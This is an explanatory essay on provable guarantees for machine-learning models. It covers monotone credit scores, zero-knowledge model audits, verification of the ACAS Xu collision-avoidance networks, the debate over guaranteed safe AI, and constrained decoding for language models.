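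In slides on the Philadelphia Fed's website, team member Cynthia Rudin reports that the best "black box" models, which people can't readily follow, reached 73% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80. The team had an interest in this result, since Rudin is a leading advocate of replacing black boxes with interpretable models, and the team both designed the winning entry and ran the models it was compared with. The gap between the readable model and the black boxes is also smaller than the variation between the ten parts of the data used for testing. The results support the claim that the readable model did about as well as the others, but not that it did better.

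The choice of inputs made more difference than the choice of model. The team cut each feature into ranges, such as "below 64" or "below 71", and tested most models both with and without this step:

| Model | AUC, original features | AUC, features cut into ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer additive model | not tested | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
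| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

On the original features, XGBoost beat logistic regression, the type of formula used for Anna and Ben. Once the features were divided into ranges, logistic regression caught up, because the formula could then give each range its own number of points instead of following a straight line. In an earlier workshop paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team argued that most algorithms perform almost equally well when every feature is meaningful in itself. Credit bureau data have such features because they summarize years of payments in figures such as the share of accounts never paid late.

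IBM won first prize with an even simpler model of two rules with three conditions each. IBM's own paper, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), reports that the model's accuracy was 72%, against about 74% for the best model. The judges showed data scientists the explanations and asked them to predict each model's output. Correct predictions counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%, which favours short rules. Chen and colleagues measured 71.1% accuracy for this type of model, but an AUC of only 0.621. Two rules sort people into just two groups, so they are little help to a lender who wants to rank applicants or move the cut-off.

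Other studies have found that simpler models are less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which combinations of many models scored 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05) higher than simpler ones. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites several more studies in which XGBoost or similar methods performed best. Some of the advantage in these studies may come from comparing flexible models with formulas that could only fit straight lines, since dividing features into ranges raised the AUC of logistic regression by 3 points on the FICO data. The FICO data also have an unusually high default rate, about half of borrowers. A lender would have to run the comparison on its own records, and with a million customers, even one AUC point could be worth a lot of money.

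### Monotonicity

A score is monotone in a feature if it only ever moves in one direction as that feature increases and everything else stays the same. For a risk score f and missed payments, the condition is

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ has more missed payments than x and is otherwise identical

In the loan formula, missing another payment can never lower an applicant's risk score, because the weight on missed payments, 0.8, is positive. More flexible models often break this rule. If few past borrowers had five missed payments and most of them happened to repay, a fitted curve can dip at five. An applicant with four missed payments could then lower her risk score by missing another. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, found dips like this in the effect of payment delays when he fitted an unrestricted model to Taiwanese credit card data.

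A monitor that checks one decision at a time can't detect a violation of monotonicity, because the condition compares two applicants, one of whom may be hypothetical. The monitor could rerun the model on altered copies of each application, but that would test only those copies. The lender therefore needs to build monotonicity into the model or prove that it holds for all inputs.

Chen and colleagues built it in through the points. One feature in the FICO data is an external risk estimate, where a higher value means a safer borrower. Everyone with a recorded value starts at −1.094 points, and the model adds risk points for each threshold the value falls below:

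| Condition | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Below 81 | 0.768 |
| Below 76 | 0.595 |
| Below 71 | 0.748 |
| Below 64 | 0.782 |

Someone with a value of 85 stays at −1.094. Someone at 73 falls below two thresholds and gets 0.269, and someone at 33 falls below all four and gets 1.799. The fitting procedure could only choose points of zero or more, so a lower value can never reduce the risk. The weights that combine the ten groups can't be negative either, so the same is true of the final score. Anyone with the table of points can verify this by checking the signs.

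Missing values are an exception. The FICO data use special codes for them, and the model gives each code its own points without restriction. A person with no recorded value could therefore score better or worse than someone with a bad recorded value.

### How boosted trees keep the order

XGBoost and similar programs build a model from many small decision trees. Each tree adds a number to an applicant's risk score, and the program builds each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. As Koklev explains, XGBoost and LightGBM, another widely used program, enforce monotonicity by restricting how a tree may split applicants into groups and what numbers it may add.

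Suppose predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise. The program tests a split between applicants with at most one missed payment and those with two or more. The best-fitting values are −0.2 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. The second value is higher, as the rule requires, so the program accepts the split. If the values were 0.3 and 0.1, it would reject the split and look for another.

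A later split could still break the order. The program next splits the group with at most one missed payment by whether repayments exceed 30% of income. The best-fitting values are −0.6 for people below 30% and 0.8 for people above it. An applicant above 30% would then get 0.8 with one missed payment but only 0.6 with two.

To prevent this, the program takes the midpoint of the first two values, (−0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.2, and passes it down as a bound. Every later value on the side with fewer missed payments must be at most 0.2, and every later value on the other side must be at least 0.2. The tree ends up like this:

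| Missed payments | Repayments up to 30% of income | Repayments above 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one | −0.6 | 0.2 (reduced from 0.8) |
| Two or more | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In this tree, an extra missed payment can now only raise an applicant's value or leave it unchanged. The same holds for every other tree, so it holds for their sum and for the probability calculated from it. The bound is stricter than this tree needed, since any value up to 0.6 would have kept the order. But the program may still split the other group, and the stricter bound leaves room for lower values there.

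Koklev measured how much the constraints reduced predictive performance by fitting models with and without them, using three programs on five public datasets. The average relative loss in AUC was 0.6% for one program and 0.9% for the other two. On the largest dataset, with over a million peer-to-peer loans and three constrained features, the loss was about 0.1%. The largest loss, between 2.0% and 2.9%, was on about 10,500 records of Polish companies, where he constrained 41 of 64 features. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose by about 13% there, which matters to a lender whose cut-off is a probability. On the smallest dataset, one program did slightly better with the constraints, but the test set had only 300 people and the difference could easily be chance.

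Koklev also deliberately reversed the constraints, forcing predicted risk to fall where it should rise. The average AUC loss for XGBoost rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset from 0.2% to 21.2%. The programs enforce a mistaken constraint as strictly as a sensible one. He therefore advises lenders to leave features such as age unconstrained, because risk may be higher for both the young and the old.

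### Neural networks and output layers

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are zero or positive and the function applied at each unit never decreases, because each layer then passes an increase on to the next. If the network must be monotone in only some features, only the weights on connections that those features can affect have to be zero or positive. The two-layer additive model is a small network of this kind, with most of the connections removed.

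Many networks use an activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If all the weights are positive, the network's output can curve upwards but never level off, so the network can't learn that the first missed payment raises a borrower's risk more than the tenth. S-shaped activation functions avoid this problem. Deep lattice networks instead learn values on a grid and interpolate between them, and they enforce monotonicity by keeping neighbouring grid values in order.

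A limit on the output itself can go into a final layer. A projection layer replaces a forbidden answer with the nearest allowed one. With several outputs and many limits, this usually means solving an optimisation problem for every input. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, avoid that by blending two answers. One comes from an ordinary network trained for accuracy, and the other from a simple "safe" function that always stays within the limits:

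output = (1 − α) × accurate answer + α × safe answer

Suppose a model proposes a monthly repayment for someone who earns 3,000, and the limit is 40% of income, or 1,200. The accurate network proposes 1,350, which is 150 too much, while the safe function proposes 900, which leaves 300 to spare. The layer uses the smallest α that brings the blend within the limit:

α = 150 ÷ (300 + 150) = 1/3

output = ⅔ × 1,350 + ⅓ × 900 = 1,200

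If the accurate answer breaks several limits, the layer does this calculation for each one and uses the largest α. With a single limit, capping the answer at 1,200 would work just as well. The method is meant for problems with dozens or hundreds of limits that interact.

The guarantee depends on the safe function, a linear formula that the designers find by optimisation before the system goes into use. They choose the formula that keeps the outputs furthest inside the limits in the worst case over a stated range of inputs. The guarantee does not cover applicants whose inputs fall outside that range. The limits must also be linear in the outputs, which rules out many conditions a lender might want.

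Constante Flores and colleagues tested the method on power grids and a bond portfolio, not on credit decisions. It broke no limits in any of the six tests. Its answers were on average up to 1.3% worse than the best possible for the grids and 2.4% worse for the portfolio. A competing network that learns to correct its violations still broke some limits in every test. The researchers describe their method as much faster than an exact optimiser, but their timings support this only for the two largest grids. On the other four problems, the optimiser was at least as fast and gave the best answer.

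### What monotonicity leaves open

The condition "all else equal" rarely holds in real life. A missed payment changes both the number of missed payments and the months since the last one. Suppose a model adds 0.8 for each missed payment, but the curve for time since the last one is unconstrained and is 1.0 lower at one month than at twelve. If a borrower who missed a payment a year ago now misses another, her risk score changes by 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Her score falls even though the model is still monotone in the number of missed payments. The lender could constrain both features if someone notices that they change together.

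A monotone model could also leave borrowers unsure what to do. Chen and colleagues quote two messages that one person could receive from a credit rating agency. One praises her for using little of her available credit, and the other warns her that having fewer than five open accounts may make her look risky. Chen and colleagues blame explanations added after the fact, but a monotone model could produce both messages, since each can be correct with everything else fixed. She still wouldn't know whether to open an account.

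Monotonicity also doesn't limit differences in how groups fare. A model can treat income and missed payments sensibly and still refuse creditworthy women far more often than creditworthy men. Only a population constraint, like the one Amsterdam tried to meet, addresses that. Hybrid scoring models add a flexible component to a readable formula and divide borrowers into segments. The 2026 paper on hybrid scoring reports finding no earlier audit of such models that checked fairness in each segment.

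Wrong data can do more harm under a monotone model in one respect, because a missed payment recorded by mistake can only raise the applicant's estimated risk or leave it unchanged. The outcome in the training data can also be misleading. Strandburg warns that model builders often settle for whatever outcome someone has already recorded for many people. Being 90 days late once in two years is easy to record, but a borrower who catches up and pays in full might have been profitable.

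### Checking a secret model

Anyone can check the signs in a published points table, but most lenders keep their models secret. Cryptography offers a way for an outsider to check a model without seeing it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual procedure with an insurance company, and it would work the same way for a lender:

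1. The lender combines its model's parameters with a random number and calculates a commitment, a string of characters that it publishes. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the lender can't later find a different model that matches it.
2. An auditor checks that the committed model has some property, such as a minimum accuracy. The lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
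3. When Anna applies, the lender sends her the result with another proof. It shows that the lender knows a model that matches the published commitment and gives 21.7% for her data.

Anna then knows that the lender scored her with the audited model, not a harsher one. She does not learn why her risk was 21.7%, and the proof would still be valid if her file contained an error.

Researchers have designed proofs for several properties. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) lets a company prove that its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes on a reference dataset. *ZK-SR117* (2026) would let banks prove fair-lending figures to their supervisors, but the current implementation lacks the separate commitment to the model's parameters that the design calls for. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass an audit on data the company already knows and still behave differently on new data.

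Proving how a model was trained takes much more work than proving a single decision. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at JPMorgan, presents a proof that a secret XGBoost model came from running the training procedure on a committed dataset. For a model with 100 trees and data on about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one, and the two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes. On a larger dataset, the proof took 53 to 93 minutes and required 154 gigabytes of traffic. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees but depends much less on the number of customers.

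This overhead is acceptable for an audit once or twice a year. But the auditor's computer has to take part throughout, so the lender can't publish one proof for everyone to check. The researchers also had to replace XGBoost's usual arithmetic because its rounding can vary between machines, which would leave no single correct calculation to verify. Their version's accuracy was within one percentage point of the standard version's.

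Monotonicity seems especially well suited to this kind of proof. At every split on missed payments, the lender would have to show that no value on the side with fewer missed payments is higher than any value on the other side. This requires only comparisons, which ZKBoost can already prove. Trees built with the midpoint rule always meet this condition. The proof would depend only on the model and cover every possible applicant, so the choice of audit data wouldn't matter.

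### What refused applicants can find out

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Unlike the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, Article 22 applies to the written 40% rule as much as to a fitted score.

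Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency. The agency used to be able to say that it made no decision, while the lender could say that it didn't know how the score worked. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German agency SCHUFA supplied her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then has to meet the conditions of Article 22, even if an employee of the lender signs the refusal.

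In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A zero-knowledge proof would not satisfy the duty to explain, because it shows only that a calculation is correct.

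The kind of explanation the court suggested is more reliable when the model is monotone. Anna's lender could tell her that, with her one missed payment, it would have accepted her at monthly repayments of 879 instead of 1,150. Because its formula is monotone, the lender would also have accepted her at any lower amount, whereas an unrestricted model might accept her at 879 and reject her at 800.

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough.

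With a points formula, the lender can take the reasons for a decision from the largest contributions. For boosted trees, the lender can use a method such as SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by comparing the model's outputs with and without it. Even a readable model can give redundant reasons. Chen and colleagues' software lists four main factors for a sample applicant with a 95.2% risk of default. Two of them are that the average age of her accounts is no more than 48 months and that it is no more than 69 months. The first implies the second, so she gets only three distinct reasons.

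## Proving how an aircraft collision-avoidance network behaves

Lenders can restrict the form of a credit model before they fit it, but researchers working on aircraft collision avoidance started with finished neural networks and tried to prove what the networks would do for every input in a stated range. They proved many statements about single decisions. Other researchers later examined whole encounters between two aircraft and found simulated near collisions that those statements had not ruled out.

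### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to give the drone one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone does not need to turn. The other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second).

The designers built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move, with penalties for near collisions and unnecessary alerts. Instead of writing these advisories by hand, they had a computer calculate the expected penalty of each advisory in each situation and store the results in a table. Although the table was calculated from probabilities, looking up the same entry always gives the same result.

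*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for computers certified for flight. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce its scores, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. They remain a research prototype. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2020, uses tables.

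Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude (nine options). It has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds), six layers of 50 units, and five outputs, one score per advisory. Each network has about 13,000 parameters. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

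Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, "clear of conflict" must not be the answer. As a formula, with the distance ρ in feet, the direction θ to the intruder and its relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

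then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest score among the four turns

No test can cover every combination of inputs in these ranges, so the researchers needed a proof.

### A proof on a very small network

Each unit in these networks adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 that computes

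y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This is true but too weak. It combines the highest value of the first term, which needs x = 1, with the lowest value of the second, which needs x to be 0.5 or less.

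Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 fixes this. Below 0.5 the second ReLU gives zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 it passes its input through, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves the property. The split helps because the network is then a linear formula on each half of the range, and on the upper half the two x's cancel. Interval arithmetic on the upper half would still give only y ≤ 1.

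Another option is to keep using interval arithmetic but cut the input range into small pieces. A piece of width w gives a bound of at most 0.5 + w, so ten pieces of width 0.1 are enough to prove a bound of 0.6. But at ten pieces per input, a network with five inputs would need 100,000 pieces, and one with ten inputs would need ten billion.

### How Reluplex works

A ReLU is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes its input through. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of on and off states would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

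Reluplex is an SMT solver that puts off these choices for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for a counterexample. During the search it lets a ReLU's output disagree with its input for a while and repairs the mismatch later. Looking for a y of at least 0.6 in the small network, it might proceed like this:

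1. It tries x = 0.6 with the second ReLU's output at 0, so y = 0.6.
2. The input to that ReLU is 0.1, so its output should also be 0.1. Correcting it lowers y to 0.5.
3. Raising x to 0.7 brings y back to 0.6, but the ReLU's output is wrong again.
4. After five repairs x has reached 1 and can go no higher, so the solver splits the problem into two cases.
5. With the ReLU off, y is at most 0.5. With it on, y is exactly 0.5. No counterexample exists, so the property holds.

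Katz and colleagues found that splitting a ReLU after five repairs worked well. The solver also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. If a ReLU's input must be positive, the ReLU is on and needs no split. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

The first test compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

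The ten properties were much harder. The head-on property held for all 42 networks tested, after nearly eight hours of computing in total. A property about distant, slow intruders took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property that forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in altitude.

Two properties were false. For one, the solver found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. The other required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable, so the error was in the specification.

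### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast on all such problems.

The proof turns a famous puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not C" as 1 − C. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

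clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly check any property of any ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

This concerns the worst case. Most networks in use don't encode hard puzzles, and some that do can still be verified. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 100 puzzles in a set of 3-SAT problems that a researcher had turned into networks this way. Each puzzle had up to 100 variables.

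### What later tools do differently

The best tools in the competition now calculate bounds for the whole network first and split only where those bounds are too loose. Their bounds are better than those of interval arithmetic because they are formulas in x instead of fixed numbers.

In the small network, the second ReLU has an input between −0.5 and 0.5. Its output is never below α × (x − 0.5), for any α from 0 to 1. The first ReLU always gives x, so

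y ≤ x − α × (x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the bound is 1, as in interval arithmetic. With α = 1, the x's cancel and the bound is 0.5, which proves the property without any split. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, runs on graphics processors and adjusts the bounds for all units together, much as training adjusts parameters. If the best bounds are still too loose, it splits a ReLU or the input range and starts again on each part.

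### Results of the competitions

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. For each question, a tool had to prove that a network satisfied a property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. Three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, so each tool took at most six hours in total. Reluplex had needed about ten days for a similar set, not counting the questions it failed to settle, though it ran on older hardware.

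| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

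A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network was manageable partly because some of the questions about it involved changing only a single pixel. The vision transformers were much smaller but harder to verify. Transformers are the type of network behind LLMs, and their calculations are more complicated than a chain of ReLUs. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make proofs easier. An LLM with 235 billion parameters is about three million times as large as those transformers.

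The percentages also depend on the choice of questions. The designers of the last three sets in the table left out questions that an older method could easily prove, so the percentages for those sets understate how often the tools would succeed on ordinary questions about the same networks.

The sentence classifier is the closest the competition came to a chatbot. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers drew a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples for 647. Many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample need not be something a user could type.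 The proofs also don't cover any new rewording that falls outside the box, and nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers.

The next competition, held in Lisbon in 2026, had the same basic arrangement, with standard file formats and the organisers running every tool themselves (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

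### Training until the constraint holds

If a proof fails after training, the developer has to retrain the network and attempt the proof again. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, instead calculate bounds on the network's output during training. They divide the input range into cells, bound the output in each cell, and train the network to reduce the sum of the worst violations those bounds allow. Once the sum reaches zero, the network satisfies the constraint everywhere in the range.

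For the small network and a limit of 0.6, a single cell gives a possible violation of 0.4, while ten cells of width 0.1 give zero. Training with a penalty, as in the grade-prediction experiment, counts only the violations that occur in the data. Here the sum covers every point in every cell, so a total of zero proves that the network never violates the limit in those cells. However, training is not guaranteed to reach zero.

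Kong and colleagues use the method to show that a machine subject to random disturbances will probably reach its goal safely. They train a network V that assigns a number to each state of the machine. V must never be negative, must be at most 1 wherever the machine can start and at least β in every unsafe state, and must fall on average as the machine moves. If V meets these conditions, the machine reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% when β = 20. The proof that V meets the conditions leaves no exceptions, but the guarantee for the machine is still a probability, and it depends on the equations for how the machine moves.

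The number of cells limits this method to about five dimensions, even though it subdivides only the cells that need it. For systems with ten or more dimensions, Kong and colleagues train on sampled states instead. They can then state with high confidence that the constraints hold in all but a small part of the range, which is a statistical guarantee like those from the 2019 experiments.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

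Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Rounding can turn a small positive result into zero, so the program may output zero even when a mathematically valid proof shows that the result is positive. In ACAS Xu, a tiny rounding error could change the advisory when two scores are almost equal.

Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness, so Reluplex could "prove" something false.

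In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On the image classifiers with 100 classes, a tool called NNV came first under strict scoring, with 190 proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and it came last. Some of these errors may come from NNV's method for large networks, which uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

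Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. One set of 50 questions tested for them with false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose own team had designed the test, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the false properties, and CORA, which came fourth, did so for 18. An engineer relying on either tool could not have told these proofs from sound ones.

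One remedy is to have the verifier write out its full proof, so that a much simpler program can check each step. Kaulen and colleagues mention a longer-term goal of requiring such proofs in the competition.

### Safe advisories and safe encounters

Even a flawless proof of the head-on property would do little to show that the drone is safe. At the speeds in the formula, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet a second, so from 1,800 feet away they would meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees a second comes far too late to keep them apart. The drone's safety depends on the advice it received in the minute or so before that.

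*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore studied complete encounters, in which each advisory changes the drone's course and so the next set of inputs. It assumed favorable conditions, in which the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. It defined a near collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

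Their method works backwards from the near collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, direction and previous advisory.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, speeds and directions to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the ones where the networks give the advisory that leads to the near collision.
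4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.
5. If the search gets that far, replay the encounter without rounding to see whether the original networks also fail.

They usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one, a slow drone started turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, more worrying failure, the drone was already leaving the path of an intruder coming up from behind when the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind the drone, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

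Random tests would easily miss some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each, the same number that developers had used to assess the original system. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, the batches averaged about 17 near collisions. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none.

The networks could still prevent many more near collisions than the rare ones they cause. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, and the networks might do well by that measure. But a good average wouldn't help the people aboard an aircraft that turned back into danger.

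Bak and Tran did prove safety for part of the speed range. Under their assumptions, no near collision occurs if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it covers only a version of the system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. Such a system behaves much like a large look-up table. Engineers could build it that way, since rounding reduces accuracy only slightly and makes the system far easier to check.

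### What aviation regulators ask for

Under the usual standards for flight software, developers are expected to trace their code back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for an individual fitted parameter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described an alternative, called learning assurance, in a 2024 concept paper. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data represent them, tests the model on separate data, and checks that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one. The paper is guidance, not law, and covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

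In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration also separates models with fixed parameters from models that keep learning, and plans to deal with the fixed ones first. France's Constitutional Council had a different reason to worry about algorithms that revise themselves, but the practical effect is similar.

Proofs can support an application for approval, but neither regulator has made them a general requirement. The competition included networks from the aerospace company Collins, which has studied formal methods with EASA. These networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The questions about them include whether the estimate moves in the right direction as the sensor readings change, the same kind of condition that lenders impose on credit scores. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 questions. The networks have up to 262,000 parameters, so current tools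 can check at least some realistic aviation models.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs for AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Clark Barrett from the Reluplex team, proposes a three-part framework. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

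Bak and Tran's study has the same structure. Its world model combines the equations of flight with the assumption that the intruder never turns, its specification is a minimum distance between the aircraft, and its verifier is the backwards search.

The main objection is that nobody can model most of the world this well. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols and holds in reality only as far as the model is accurate. Aircraft in flight obey a few well-known equations, but there are no comparable ones for how a new molecule will affect the human body or what a reader will do with a chatbot's answer. Even with a perfect model, people would need to measure the starting conditions accurately and keep inspecting the equipment to make sure it still matched the model.

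Supporters reply that a world model can be incomplete if it is cautious, meaning that it allows for everything that might plausibly happen without predicting which of those things will. It also only needs to cover the task at hand, such as running part of a power grid. A runtime monitor could compare the model with events and switch control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. AI systems could write much of the models and proofs, while people check the results.

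A cautious model can easily make safety impossible to prove. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight. If their model had let it turn freely, no advisory could have guaranteed safety against an intruder that was faster than the drone and trying to hit it. A designer therefore has to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely, and the proof depends on that judgement being right. People can test such assumptions against experience when the task is narrow, the measurements are good and the physics is well understood. It is hard to see how anyone could even write the specification for a general-purpose assistant, since whether an answer is harmful often depends on who reads it.

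The largest public attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), designed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to develop mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs, fund a new group to train AI systems to use those tools, and test the results in areas such as energy and transport. ARIA appears to have dropped the plan for the new group in late 2025, as general-purpose AI models were rapidly getting better at mathematics, and to have concentrated on the tools. The programme has not yet produced a safety guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

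## Forcing a language model's output into a fixed format

Operators of a commercial LLM can easily restrict what it is able to output, although nobody can yet prove much about what a network that large will output. In the mortgage experiment, researchers masked every token except "A" and "B". Constrained decoding extends this to whole documents by changing the permitted tokens at every step.

Programs that act on an LLM's answer usually need it in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores values under named fields, as in `{"refund": 45}`. A schema specifies which fields the answer must have and what kind of value each may hold.

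### Masking tokens step by step

Suppose a shop lets an LLM propose refunds, and its schema requires a single field called "refund" that holds a whole number from 0 to 200. Constrained decoding then works as follows:

1. Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states that each list which characters may come next. One state expects the opening bracket, and later ones expect the field name, the digits and the closing bracket.
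2. At each step, the software finds every token that could follow the text so far and still leave a way to finish a valid answer. A token can cover several characters, so the software may have to follow it through several states.
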